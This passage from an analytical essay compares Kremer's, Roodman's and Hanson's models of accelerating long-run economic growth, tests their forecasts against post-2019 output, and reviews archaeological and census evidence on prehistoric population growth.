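Over the past thousand years the figures fit the equation well. Population rose elevenfold between 1000 and 1960, and its growth rate also rose about elevenfold, from 0.19% a year in the eleventh century to 2.0% in the 1960s, though in some of the centuries between, population stagnated or fell. The earlier figures fit less well. Between 5000 and 4000 BC, population grew about ten times faster than the modern ratio of growth rate to population would imply. Kremer's regressions over the whole period give estimates of B of 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the data and specification.

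He also tested the mechanism without extrapolating a single curve, by comparing societies that had no technological contact with each other. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This is useful evidence that population size matters, but very few societies have been that isolated.

Kremer considered an objection from Charles Jones, who argued that there was no reason for the growth of technology to be exactly proportional to population. Existing knowledge might make new discoveries easier or harder. Jones's more general equation is

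dA/dt = g·p·A^φ

With φ = 1 this is Kremer's original assumption. With φ = 0 each discovery adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage. Combining it with the Malthusian link gives a scale exponent of

B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ)

With land's share at one third, B falls to 2/3 when φ is 0 and reaches zero only when φ is −2. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, because each improvement increases the number of people looking for new ones.

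### When extra output stops producing extra people

In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond to income. As technological progress speeds up, births can no longer keep pace and income per head begins to rise. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth slows, which removes the third link of the loop.

If population stops growing and φ = 1, technology continues to improve at the constant rate g·p, so growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology is g·p/A^(1−φ), which falls as A rises, because the same number of people are making discoveries but each discovery is a smaller proportion of what is already known. With φ below 1, technology can grow at a constant rate only if population also grows, and that rate is n/(1−φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1% and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and if n then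 falls to zero, that rate gradually declines toward zero.

Acceleration stops in both cases. Kremer's model therefore explains the long acceleration and also predicts its end, and the demographic transition has broken the link between output and births that he relied on. Further acceleration would require output to produce ideas in some way other than through more births. A richer world can, for example, train more of its people as researchers or give them better equipment. That is limited if only people can do research, since the share of them who do it cannot exceed 100%.

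### Roodman's random histories

Roodman models world product instead of population because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. In his model, output feeds back directly into growth, whether or not it produces more people. Although his paper reached a public preprint server in May 2026, it is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019, so its estimate is not new.

His main innovation is the treatment of chance. Kremer's regressions add an independent random error to growth in each interval. In a model where size drives growth, that is inconsistent. An epidemic that reduces output this century also reduces growth in the next, and so affects everything afterwards. Errors over ten years therefore cannot behave like two independent five-year errors added together. Roodman instead lets a small shock strike at every moment and feed into later growth:

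dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s comes from the hyperbolic equation. The term with δ allows for depreciation, such as the loss of knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random step and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Roodman chose this form of the random term partly for convenience. Rewriting the equation in terms of X = Y^(−B), which falls in a straight line when there are no shocks or depreciation, turns it into one that economists already use to model interest rates. X reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The probabilities in this equation have exact formulas, so he can find the constants that make the actual record most likely. But B also determines how the size of the shocks changes with output, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been.

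He fitted the equation to data from 10,000 BC onwards, using one figure per decade after 1950 and giving the most ancient figures about a third as much weight as modern ones. He then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

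B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so exponential growth (B = 0) is eleven standard errors away. The median explosion year is 2047, give or take 16 years at 95% confidence. He had hoped that adding chance to the model would make an explosion merely possible, but starting from output in 2019, the probability that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation and its fitted constants are correct, and the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in 10⁶⁹.

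The date depends moderately on the data:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, from 10,000 BC | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
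| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures affect the predicted date of the explosion surprisingly little, but recent data affect it much more. Adding the data from 2001 to 2019 moves the date from 2031 to 2047, so the explosion was still 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 in 2000. A median date of 2047 also requires growth of roughly 6.5% a year in 2019, well above the actual rate.

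Another weakness is that the fitted model, when started a million years ago, gives a 98% chance that humanity's economy never takes off. It takes off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, since only a species whose economy took off could study its own growth. But he is certain that the model is incomplete. It does not track population and income per head separately, so it cannot reproduce the Malthusian balance that kept early societies stable, and it applies the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

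### What an impossible forecast could mean

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks the equation leaves out something that becomes important at very high growth rates, and he suggests three candidates.

The equation assumes that every innovation spreads instantly, which may be a harmless simplification when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Delays would keep output finite, although it could still become enormous. The model also fixes how output is divided between consumption and investment, but people living through explosive growth would surely change that division.

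The third is natural resources, which Roodman adds to a more detailed model as a stock that renews slowly and that production depletes. Renewal makes the takeoff come about a thousand years earlier, but the takeoff then exhausts the resources and output collapses to nearly zero. A model can therefore reproduce the long acceleration without reaching infinity, so the absurd forecast is not enough to reject the whole class of models.

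He concludes only that the record shows the human economy is unstable and might grow explosively or collapse, with artificial intelligence the most plausible route to explosive growth. That is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, and it is about as much as the model can support.

### Why constant growth needs explaining

Roodman argues that acceleration is the natural thing to expect and that steady growth needs a special reason, whereas most economists would say the reverse. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, settles at a constant rate only because it assumes that technology and labour grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model.

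Open Philanthropy's post illustrates what happens without that assumption. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, raising them from 2 to 6. Each has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The generation after that adds 36 units to each input, and output rises 49-fold.

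In the full mathematical version, Roodman finds that if output feeds back into every input, constant positive growth is possible only when the model's constants satisfy an exact equality. Otherwise growth rates explode or sink to the rate of depreciation. Growth can still explode even if ideas get harder to find. Roodman converts one pessimistic estimate of American research productivity since 1930 into a value for his model, which implies a B of about 0.15 by his approximate formulas. At 3.5% growth, the explosion would be about 190 years away.

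This argument requires every important input to respond to output, and population no longer does. Roodman's example allows richer societies to invest less of their output in having children, but only slightly less. Doubling technology reduces the number of people that a given output adds by about 7%, so rising output can still add more people. In reality, birth rates have fallen while output has risen many times over. Roodman also shows that steady growth becomes possible once some input grows independently of output, so the argument depends on how essential human labour and human researchers are.

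His point about steady growth is still somewhat persuasive. Jones suggests population growth as the natural source of a constant growth rate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1820. Population growth alone doesn't explain that steadiness. But the American figures are much more reliable than those for ancient world product, and they show two centuries without obvious acceleration in income per head. The lack of an explanation for steady growth is a reason to doubt that it will last, but not evidence that faster growth is about to follow.

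### What each model does with its errors

Roodman's criticism of Hanson is partly theoretical. One can derive a sum of exponentials from a theory of how an economy's present state determines its next change, but Hanson does not. In Hanson's equations, nothing that happens in a farming economy causes industry to appear, and the formula he fitted does not include the minimum scale he suggests for each mode.

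Hanson's model also lacks a statistical account of how chance moves output away from the curve. Without one, nobody can say how likely the data would be under either of his two fits, so their average errors of 1.7% and 1.8% are hard to interpret. By Roodman's account, Kremer was the only earlier author in this literature to test a growth model of this kind with econometrics.

However, Roodman notes that Hanson's reasoning also leads to a singularity if it is extended past the next mode. If every mode brings the same number of doublings and grows 150 times faster than the one before, all the modes after the next one would together last less than 1% as long as that mode.

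Roodman's explicit treatment of error also reveals the main weakness of his model. If the model were right, actual output should fall above and below its predictions in no particular order. He checked this by fitting the model only to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the range the model predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of that range, and all four figures since 1990 were low. The preferred fit passes a formal test of whether the errors are distributed as the model implies, but he concedes that it may pass only because it uses so few observations. With yearly data after 1950, the model fails both that test and a test of whether the errors are independent.

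The model assumes brief, independent shocks, but its errors run in one direction for a century. The margin of 16 years around 2047 is therefore too narrow, and the probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ has little meaning outside the equation. The pattern of the errors also favors the view that growth comes in distinct modes, since a jump in the growth rate followed by a long period of steady growth would produce figures that are first above the model's predictions and later below them.

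## What the two models forecast from the same present

Roodman fitted his equation to data ending in 2019, when world product was about $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. Starting from that year, the continuous model forecasts a growth rate that rises every year until the explosion date. The mode model instead forecasts that growth will stay roughly at its current rate for an unknown number of years, then become more than a hundred times faster within a few years.

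### Accelerating growth since 2019

A simplified version of the continuous forecast, without shocks or depreciation, depends only on the scale exponent, B, and the explosion date. Roodman's B is 0.55 and his median explosion date is 2047, which was 28 years away in 2019. Output doubles each time the remaining time shrinks to 2^(−0.55), or 68%, of its previous length. The first doubling therefore takes 8.9 years, until late 2027, and the next three take 6.1, 4.1 and 2.8 years.

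| Year | Output in the continuous model (2019 = 1) | Growth rate in that year | Output at a steady 3.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 6.5% | 1 |
| 2026 | 1.7 | 8.7% | 1.3 |
| 2030 | 2.5 | 11% | 1.5 |
| 2035 | 4.7 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 2040 | 12 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 2045 | 121 | 91% | 2.5 |

The growth rates in the third column compound continuously. The last column extends the average growth of 2000 to 2019.

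Output in 2026 is far below 1.7 times its 2019 level. Given the International Monetary Fund's figures for 2025 and 2026, growth from 2020 to 2024 would have had to average nearly 10% a year to reach that ratio, and that period began with the pandemic recession. If output had kept growing at its earlier average of 3.6% a year, the ratio would be 1.28, and the true figure is probably a little lower. Hanson's two fits come closer. Without De Long's allowance for new goods, the four-term sum gives about 1.3 and the CES version about 1.4.

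This shortfall counts less against Roodman's full model, which includes shocks. He puts the probability that the economy never explodes at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ starting from 10,000 BC and about 10⁻⁶⁹ starting from 2019. These two probabilities are enough to estimate roughly how large the shocks in his equation are. On that estimate, output in 2026 has an 80% chance of being between 1.1 and 2.6 times its 2019 level, and about a one in five chance of being 1.28 times that level or less. There is also an 80% chance that the explosion comes between about 2041 and 2056.

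One result with a one-in-five chance means little by itself. But Roodman found that each figure since 1960 falls lower in its predicted range under his model than the one before, and the years since 2019 continue the pattern.

The slow years also push back the explosion date. If output in 2026 is 1.28 times its 2019 level, the time left is 28 × 1.28^(−0.55), or about 24 years, so the date moves to around 2050. The explosion is only about three and a half years closer, although seven years have passed. Refitting the equation with the new data would probably push the date later still, as adding the 2001–2019 data did.

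The growth rate gives a much later date than the level of output does. In the simplified model the time left is 1/(B × growth rate), which at 3.5% growth is 52 years, or about 2078. If the equation described the present economy well, the two dates would be close together. Roodman's equation uses only the level, so slow growth counts as chance and should end at once. From actual output in 2026, the equation predicts growth of more than 7% next year.

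### A jump after decades of steady growth

Hanson illustrates the alternative with a successor mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks, the slowest of the three rates his CES fit suggested. He assumes a transition as gradual as the industrial one. The starting date is arbitrary, and he says a transition at any other time would look very similar.

In his example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, compared with less than 0.4% the year before. These are percentages of the growth rate itself, so growth of 6% a year would become about 6.4%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040. That earlier growth was roughly 28 doublings, which the new mode would complete in about 64 weeks at full speed.

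Few people would recognise the change in 2041, because the growth rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The International Monetary Fund forecasts a decrease of the same size between 2025 and 2026, and nobody thinks that decrease marks the end of an era. People would recognise the increase as the start of a larger change only in the following years.

The time people would have to react depends on the assumed sharpness of the transition. With the power of 0.094 that Hanson fitted to industry, the new mode's weight in total growth would take three years to rise from one tenth to nine tenths. With the power of 2.4 that he fitted to farming, it would take about six weeks. Hanson has only these two estimates, and the model gives no basis for predicting which of them a third transition would resemble.

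The continuous model implies a much longer warning. Growth reaches 10% a year about 18 years before the explosion date, 20% nine years before and 100% a little under two years before. People would see more than a decade of unprecedented growth before that date.

Another few decades of growth at 3 or 4% would therefore count heavily against the continuous model as Roodman fitted it. On the same rough calculation as before, his equation gives only about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 2060 without an explosion. The mode model is harder to refute, mainly because it predicts less. It predicts steady growth until a transition begins, with no comparable deadline for that transition. Hanson's sample dates could pass without a transition, as three of them had when he published them, and a defender could say that industry is a long mode.

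The two models also differ on how fast growth can become. Once a successor mode dominates, the economy grows no faster than that mode's doubling time allows until another mode arrives. In the continuous model, the growth rate rises without limit as the explosion date approaches.

Neither equation caps the level of output, although Hanson and Roodman both expect a cap in reality. Hanson considers a "slow" successor mode that doubles output every two years and lasts for twenty doublings, more than any economic mode so far. It would end after forty years with the economy a million times larger. He does not know how many faster modes could follow before growth ran into physical limits, but thinks the economy would very likely reach those limits within a few decades at most. One limit Roodman names is usable energy, which production uses up and which the sun and the earth's interior supply in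 only limited amounts each year.

### Where the forecasts meet

Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of ever faster growth modes. He found it more reasonable to ask whether one more might follow the four so far, counting the growth of animal brains. Roodman noted that the series, if extended forever, reaches infinity at a finite date, and a short calculation gives that date.

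Suppose that each mode raises output by D doublings, that output in the present mode doubles every τ years, and that each new mode makes growth faster by a factor of 2^(BD). The present mode lasts Dτ years, the next one Dτ × 2^(−BD), and so on. Together they last

Dτ / (1 − 2^(−BD))

years, which is finite whenever B is above 0. The continuous model has an explosion date under exactly the same condition. If industry lasts eight doublings of 15 years each, nearly all of the total is its own 120 years, because the later modes are so short.

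The letter B means nearly the same thing in both models. On a graph of the growth rate against output, with logarithmic scales, the continuous model is a straight line with slope B. The mode model is a staircase, and its average slope is the number of times the doubling time halves at a transition, divided by the number of times output doubled during the mode before. Hanson's two fits give these slopes:

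| Fit | Hunting to farming | Farming to industry | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 7.9/8.9 = 0.89 | 7.2/7.6 = 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Four-term sum | 8.1/8.7 = 0.93 | 5.8/10.7 = 0.54 | 0.72 |

For the four-term sum, the second column counts the unnamed mode with a 58-year doubling time as part of the transition from farming to industry.

Hanson's preferred fit therefore implies more acceleration per doubling of output than Roodman's. The four-term sum gives 0.54 from farming to industry, almost the same as the 0.55 Roodman estimated from data starting in 10,000 BC. The closeness of the match is partly luck, but some agreement is natural because both numbers measure how much faster the economy grew relative to how much larger it became. The models differ mainly in the timing of the acceleration.

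That disagreement greatly changes the forecast dates. At 3.5% growth and a slope of 0.9, a continuous model puts the explosion about 32 years away. A mode model with the same average slope and eight doublings per step allows anything from almost no time to about 160 years before the next step begins, depending on how much of the present step is already over. The range is so wide because today's growth rate, which sets the date in the continuous model once the slope is given, indicates only how long a whole step might last in the mode model.

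In *a note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, argues that the difference matters little for the larger question, because both approaches imply a dramatic acceleration this century, with infinite growth or fundamental limits not long afterwards. He allows that Hanson's approach could delay this modestly into the 22nd century. He calls Hanson's extrapolation less straightforward, because he sees no strong reason to think that modes follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed, but still considers it a reasonable best guess.

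Karnofsky is partly trying to answer the claim that growth has always been constant, and that anyone who predicts artificial intelligence will change this therefore bears an especially heavy burden of proof. Either model is enough for that, since neither has constant growth over the long run. He admits that his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rest on growth modes alone. His theoretical argument that automating research and production would cause explosive growth does not depend on the historical curve, although he cited the curve to support it.

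The agreement he describes is real, but it supports a forecast less than agreement between two independent methods would, because Hanson and Roodman use overlapping data and both extend a record in which growth has sped up enormously. Their forecasts also depend on different conditions. If Roodman's equation is right, acceleration follows from the size of the economy and is practically certain. Hanson's forecast assumes that a faster mode is possible, and his equations contain no new mode unless someone adds one.

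Garfinkel and Roodman discussed whether to expect another jump in growth in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Garfinkel doubts the continuous model, but he thought someone fully convinced by the episodic model should still put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on their starting assumptions. He gave no date for it. Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past, although he built the continuous model.

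Roodman also observed that anyone who gives his model even a little credence ends up with an infinite average forecast. Some of the model's forecasts are of infinite output, so the average is infinite even when a large share of conventional forecasts is mixed in. An infinite average has no literal meaning for a finite world, but it explains why he treats the model as a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, even though he does not believe its dates.

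### Average errors and adjustable constants

If the record clearly favored one model, that model's forecast would deserve more trust. Hanson's comparison seems to favor his own models, since each of his fits has an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for the simple hyperbola. His fits are also more flexible, because the four-term sum has eight adjustable constants (a starting size and a doubling time for each term), while a hyperbola has at most three. Even so, five extra constants would not normally cut the error by four fifths if the 54 data points were independent tests.

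The figures are not independent, though. Hanson's curves leave out long swings, which push neighbouring figures off the curves in the same direction, and many of the figures come from the same few compilers.

Hanson's comparison also doesn't fairly test the modern continuous model. He fitted a fixed curve to the level of output. If a series of epidemics had delayed growth by a thousand years, output would have stayed below such a curve from then on, and every later figure would have counted as another error. Roodman's method predicts each figure from the one before it, so a setback counts against the model only once. Hanson's 10% therefore measures how badly a hyperbola without shocks describes history, not whether larger economies tend to grow faster.

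Roodman compares his equation with exponential growth at a single rate throughout history and rejects the single rate overwhelmingly. He doesn't compare it with the obvious rival, a series of growth modes with different rates. Garfinkel pointed out that his own question differed from Roodman's, since he wanted to compare the continuous model with a step change around the industrial revolution. Roodman's B is eleven standard errors from zero, which shows that growth accelerated, but both sides already accept that.

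### Simplicity against historical narrative

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, defended the continuous model as simpler. Roodman's equation has only four parameters, including one for the size of the shocks. A model with three exponentials requires a growth rate for each period and dates for the two changes, even without shocks. Extra parameters let a model fit almost any data better, so a better fit is weaker evidence for it.

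He later put this in terms of probability. Even someone who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely would have to divide the probability of the more complicated kind among many more combinations of rates and dates, so any particular version of it would start out less likely than a particular version of the simpler kind.

Christiano also thought Garfinkel was using two standards of evidence. He argued that the main reason to consider three exponentials is a popular impression that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. Someone who dismisses the ancient population figures as guesswork should not rely on an impression that comes from similar guesswork. And in the one period with fairly good data, since 1500, growth accelerated over several centuries, which three constant rates fit very badly.

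Garfinkel replied that if an agricultural economy was turning into an industrial one in those centuries, there is no reason to expect world growth to look like the sum of two exponentials. New methods spread unevenly between countries, and crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and corn, probably caused part of the population increase in the Old World. The figures are still guesses for much of the world, so he would not infer much from the exact shape of the curve.

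This is a reasonable defence of growth modes, but it makes them harder to test. In Hanson's CES fit, all the reliable data come from inside the industrial transition. If the mode model allows almost any path during a transition, good data from the last five centuries cannot count against it. Data from the farming era could, but nobody trusts those figures.

Christiano, who favors the continuous model, agreed that there is little evidence of continuous acceleration within the farming era without the population figures for AD 1 to 1500. He also said that if those figures are right, growth in that period was unusually slow for the continuous model, as it has been in recent decades. Both slow periods fit constant exponential growth better, although he noted that Hanson's actual fit does not predict the recent slowdown either.

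Another commenter found the argument from parameters only mildly persuasive, arguing that knowledge of how similar systems behave should easily outweigh a modest difference in complexity. In this commenter's view, there are concrete, fairly convincing stories about what caused the great shifts in growth, while explanations of continuous growth tend to rely on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital".

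Christiano answered that if dozens of separate inventions and institutions each raised growth a little, their effects would blend into a continuous, gradual acceleration. He thought only the change from foraging to farming had an obvious reason to be abrupt. Total food is the food people find plus the food they produce. If production grows steadily while the amount they find does not, the total grows faster once production makes up a large share of it.

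The two then disagreed about how individual industries develop. The commenter described rapid improvement followed by a plateau, with many such curves nested inside one another, and expected the same pattern in the whole economy. Christiano said that semiconductors, batteries, farming and manufacturing had improved fairly steadily over decades or longer. A third participant cited published price trends in support of Christiano, but the commenter thought several of those graphs seemed to level off. Nobody ran the regressions that might have settled the disagreement. Even a clear answer would have been weak evidence about the world economy, since many short bursts of progress can add up to either a smooth curve or a few large steps.

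Garfinkel relied more on the differences between kinds of society. Nomadic foragers can accumulate very little capital. Farmers can clear land, breed better crops and keep draft animals, while industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed constants described growth in all three. He also doubted hyperbolic forecasts in general, because a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably whenever a growth rate has recently increased a great deal, and he suspected that such an increase is more often than not a one-off change.

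The last argument deserves more weight than the list of differences because it concerns forecasting directly. Christiano objected to the list because, if many separate factors raised growth, one would expect them to change at different times, and growth would again rise gradually. Garfinkel answered that the factors influenced one another and apparently did change within the same few centuries. He concluded that the two accounts were at least comparably plausible and said his confidence in either was not very stable.

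### What a better fit would mean

Roodman asked what "fits better" means. If someone claims only that population follows a certain curve plus an error, any curve qualifies, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error can absorb any difference between the curve and the data. The claim becomes testable only with assumptions about how the errors behave, for example that they average zero and that one error does not help to predict the next.

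His example is an S-shaped curve that levels off in 1950 while population keeps growing. Every later figure lies above the curve, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape even if the average error is small. Roodman's model, unlike Hanson's, includes such a statement about errors. He had hoped to find out whether the apparent jumps could be noise around a smooth acceleration. Output in 1820 was surprisingly high by his model's standards, so he concluded that within his model the jumps could not be just noise.

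He also thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel mostly tested whether B = 1, meaning that growth is proportional to the size of the economy. Rejecting that doesn't settle the main question, which is whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed. His own regression on the population figures up to 1700 gave a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes both steady exponential growth and acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's estimate. He gave the result little weight because the data are so poor and his treatment of errors was simpler than Roodman's.

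A fair comparison would need a mode model with its own random component, fitted in the same way as Roodman's model and penalised for its extra parameters. Roodman knew of no simple theory of this kind, in which the present state of the economy determines when growth next jumps, and he was still looking for an elegant way to simulate one.

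## Before industry: foraging and the coming of farming

The change from foraging to farming is the earlier of the two jumps in the mode model. If growth jumped from one steady rate to another, forager populations should have grown at a slow, roughly constant rate and farming populations at a much faster one. The rate should also have changed where and when people began to farm.

### Food found and food produced

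In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, even Christiano accepted that this change could have been abrupt, because food production would drive growth in the total once it exceeded the food people found. We can roughly estimate how long that would take by assuming that found food grows at Hanson's fitted foraging rate of 0.0003% a year and produced food at his fitted farming rate of 0.076%.

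| Share of food that people produce | Growth of total food per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 0.038% |
| 90% | 0.069% |

In this simple sum, the share takes about 5,800 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With the sharper transition Hanson fitted, the rise takes about 2,400 years, centred on 4856 BC. The farming transition was therefore abrupt only compared with how slowly everything else grew. Christiano added that better tools also help people find food, which would blur the change further.

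The mechanism does not explain why people began to farm. Hanson suggested that foragers first had to live densely enough. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter by economists, argues instead that environmental shocks led people to migrate and that these migrations triggered cultivation.

Birchenall tested whether larger populations were quicker to invent farming, as Kremer's model suggests. Genetic diversity indicates that sub-Saharan Africa had the largest or the oldest population before farming, yet farming began there late. Birchenall concludes that each technological revolution started in a relatively backward region, whose people then overtook the leaders. But he says that current methods cannot separate the effect of a population's size on its diversity from the effect of its age. If Africa's population was merely older, his test is weak evidence about the effect of size.

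### How fast foragers grew

The three population figures behind Hanson's foraging rate look like steady growth. Population doubles every 221,000 years between 2 million and 750,000 BC, and every 247,000 years from then until 10,000 BC.

However, this steadiness comes largely from Hanson's decision to date the middle figure to the midpoint of its source's range, 1 million to 500,000 BC. Growth slows if the earliest date is used, with the doubling time rising from 177,000 to 330,000 years, and accelerates if the latest is used, with the doubling time falling from 266,000 to 163,000 years.

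The figure for 2 million BC comes from genetic evidence, which measures effective population size. This is roughly the number of people in an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. One commenter on Garfinkel's review objected that this number can fall while the actual population rises. If a tribe with better technology wipes out a distant tribe and takes its land, the total population may grow while much of the genetic diversity is lost. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in effective population size would roughly track actual population growth, but he largely conceded the point.

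Hanson also cites a genetic study that could not reject exponential growth from 2 million BC to 10,000 BC. This is weak support because the evidence is so imprecise that it would not rule out many other patterns. Birchenall notes that researchers cannot even tell from present-day genetic diversity whether a population stayed small for a very long time or was larger and repeatedly crashed.

Christiano thought that exactly zero growth before farming would undermine the continuous model, in which any population above zero grows. He believed early growth was slow but positive. Garfinkel expected the period to be messy, with human evolution and changes in climate explaining most of the variation.

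### Growth rates from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population growth rates without knowing how many people were alive. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period gives a rough index of population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Because each date is uncertain, they added up the dates' probability distributions. They also corrected for the loss of older material, using a formula in which a deposit from 13,000 years ago is less than half as likely to survive as one from 6,000 years ago.

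Between those two dates, the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado increased by 0.041% a year, plus or minus 0.003 points. At that rate a population doubles every 1,700 years. Published estimates gave about the same rate for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, and for Australia and North America as a whole. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and suggested that the world's climate or human biology had set it instead. A commentary in the same journal, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (Bettinger 2016), accepted both the method and the result.

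This finding counts against Hanson's account, because the foragers' rate of 0.04% is about 130 times his foraging rate and half his farming rate. Most of the rise from one rate to the other would therefore have happened without farming. Growth must still have sped up at some point. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the world's population had always grown at 0.04%, the billion people of 1800 would have descended from only a few individuals 50,000 years ago. But growth could have sped up long before farming, or when the climate became warmer and more stable about 12,000 years ago.

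Zahid and colleagues' rate may overstate long-run growth, because they fitted it to the part of the Wyoming and Colorado record in which population was clearly rising. From 6,000 to 3,000 years ago, population levelled off and then declined. Even without the decline, growth over the whole 10,000 years would have averaged only 0.029%. The decline does not appear in the data for all of North America, but the growth estimate from them has a wide margin of error, at 0.05% plus or minus 0.03 percentage points.

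Zahid and colleagues also checked their result against what they called completely independent estimates of world population, which do not use radiocarbon. But those estimates come from HYDE, so they rest largely on the guesses of McEvedy and Jones.

A more basic difficulty is that such a rate is a long-run average, which can hide large shorter-term changes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, note that archaeological estimates are orders of magnitude lower than growth rates recorded among recent foragers. They argue that archaeological data are too coarse to detect how populations changed. For example, a population that grew by 1% a year but lost a little over 60% of its people once a century would have a long-run average growth rate of about 0.04% a year.

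The same problem affects the comparison with Hanson's figure. An average over two million years covers many more disasters, including several ice ages, than an average over seven thousand. Foragers may have grown at 0.04% in many favorable periods and later lost the gains. If so, the gap between 0.0003% and 0.04% partly reflects the different lengths of time over which the rates were measured.

### Surges at different dates

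*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found, by contrast, that population growth rates rose after farming arrived. It used the proportion of immature skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries as a measure of fertility. Radiocarbon dates showed the same pattern, and the two kinds of evidence were significantly correlated.

This need not contradict Zahid and colleagues. They accept that fertility rose with farming, perhaps by two births per woman, but note that mortality cannot be inferred from cemeteries. On their assumptions, women needed an average of 4.11 births to keep population growing at 0.04% a year, and just 4.15 would have doubled that rate. Fertility could not have stayed two births higher for long without a matching rise in deaths. Farming could therefore have caused a surge in population growth lasting some centuries while leaving the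 average growth rate over many thousands of years almost unchanged.

Several regional studies show surges of this kind, with varying connections to farming:

- *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean. Activity began to increase around 6150 BC, peaked around 5550 BC and then declined for about a thousand years.
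- In southern Scandinavia, according to *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B (2800–2350 BCE)*, population was stable from 2850 to 2400 BC, boomed between 2150 and 1900 BC, and then fell suddenly.
- On the Japanese island of Kyushu, growth changed considerably about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* cautions that growth rates measured over such a short period are not comparable with long-run ones.
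- In eastern North America the order was reversed. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel found population nearly doubling about 6,900 years ago and growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People probably domesticated plants there only about 5,000 years ago. The study, *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, covers the area around the seven sites with the earliest known domesticated plants in the region.

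The American case fits Hanson's idea that farming could begin only once the population was dense enough, but not the idea that farming caused the growth.

Garfinkel found a similar pattern in the papers he reviewed. Most of their graphs show a short, very large increase in population, which the papers often attribute to the start of intensive agriculture. In many graphs, population then stays flat or falls. Average growth over the few thousand years around a surge was comparable to the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500.

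Christiano was not convinced, even though two exponentials seemed to fit each region. The change between them came at a different date each time, and he had found that two spliced exponentials could also fit histories simulated from continuous models with random shocks. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population while people are changing how they live and what they make, since a farming village may leave more datable material per person than a foraging camp. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for choosing between the models. He was also unsure whether archaeologists define "intensive agriculture" independently of the population growth it is supposed to explain.

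If the regional surges are real, they complicate both models. When regions surge at dates spread over several thousand years, the world total accelerates gradually even though each region changes abruptly. And if a surge ends in stagnation, the region does not settle at the new steady rate that Hanson's model requires. Garfinkel mentions an account in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough lets it rise again. The alternative to hyperbolic growth that he finds most likely is that growth in each era followed no simple curve but stayed below a rough upper limit.

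### China's censuses

China has by far the longest series of population counts. *Fact or Fiction?* (Deng 2003) lists 104 official censuses between AD 2 and 1911, an average of one every 15 years. Their totals fluctuate sharply. In 1960 the demographer John Durand kept only about two dozen of them, which gave a much smoother curve. By Deng's account, McEvedy and Jones went further and largely ignored the censuses. He suspects that they imposed a European pattern on China, because all the main regions in their atlas follow the same smooth curve.

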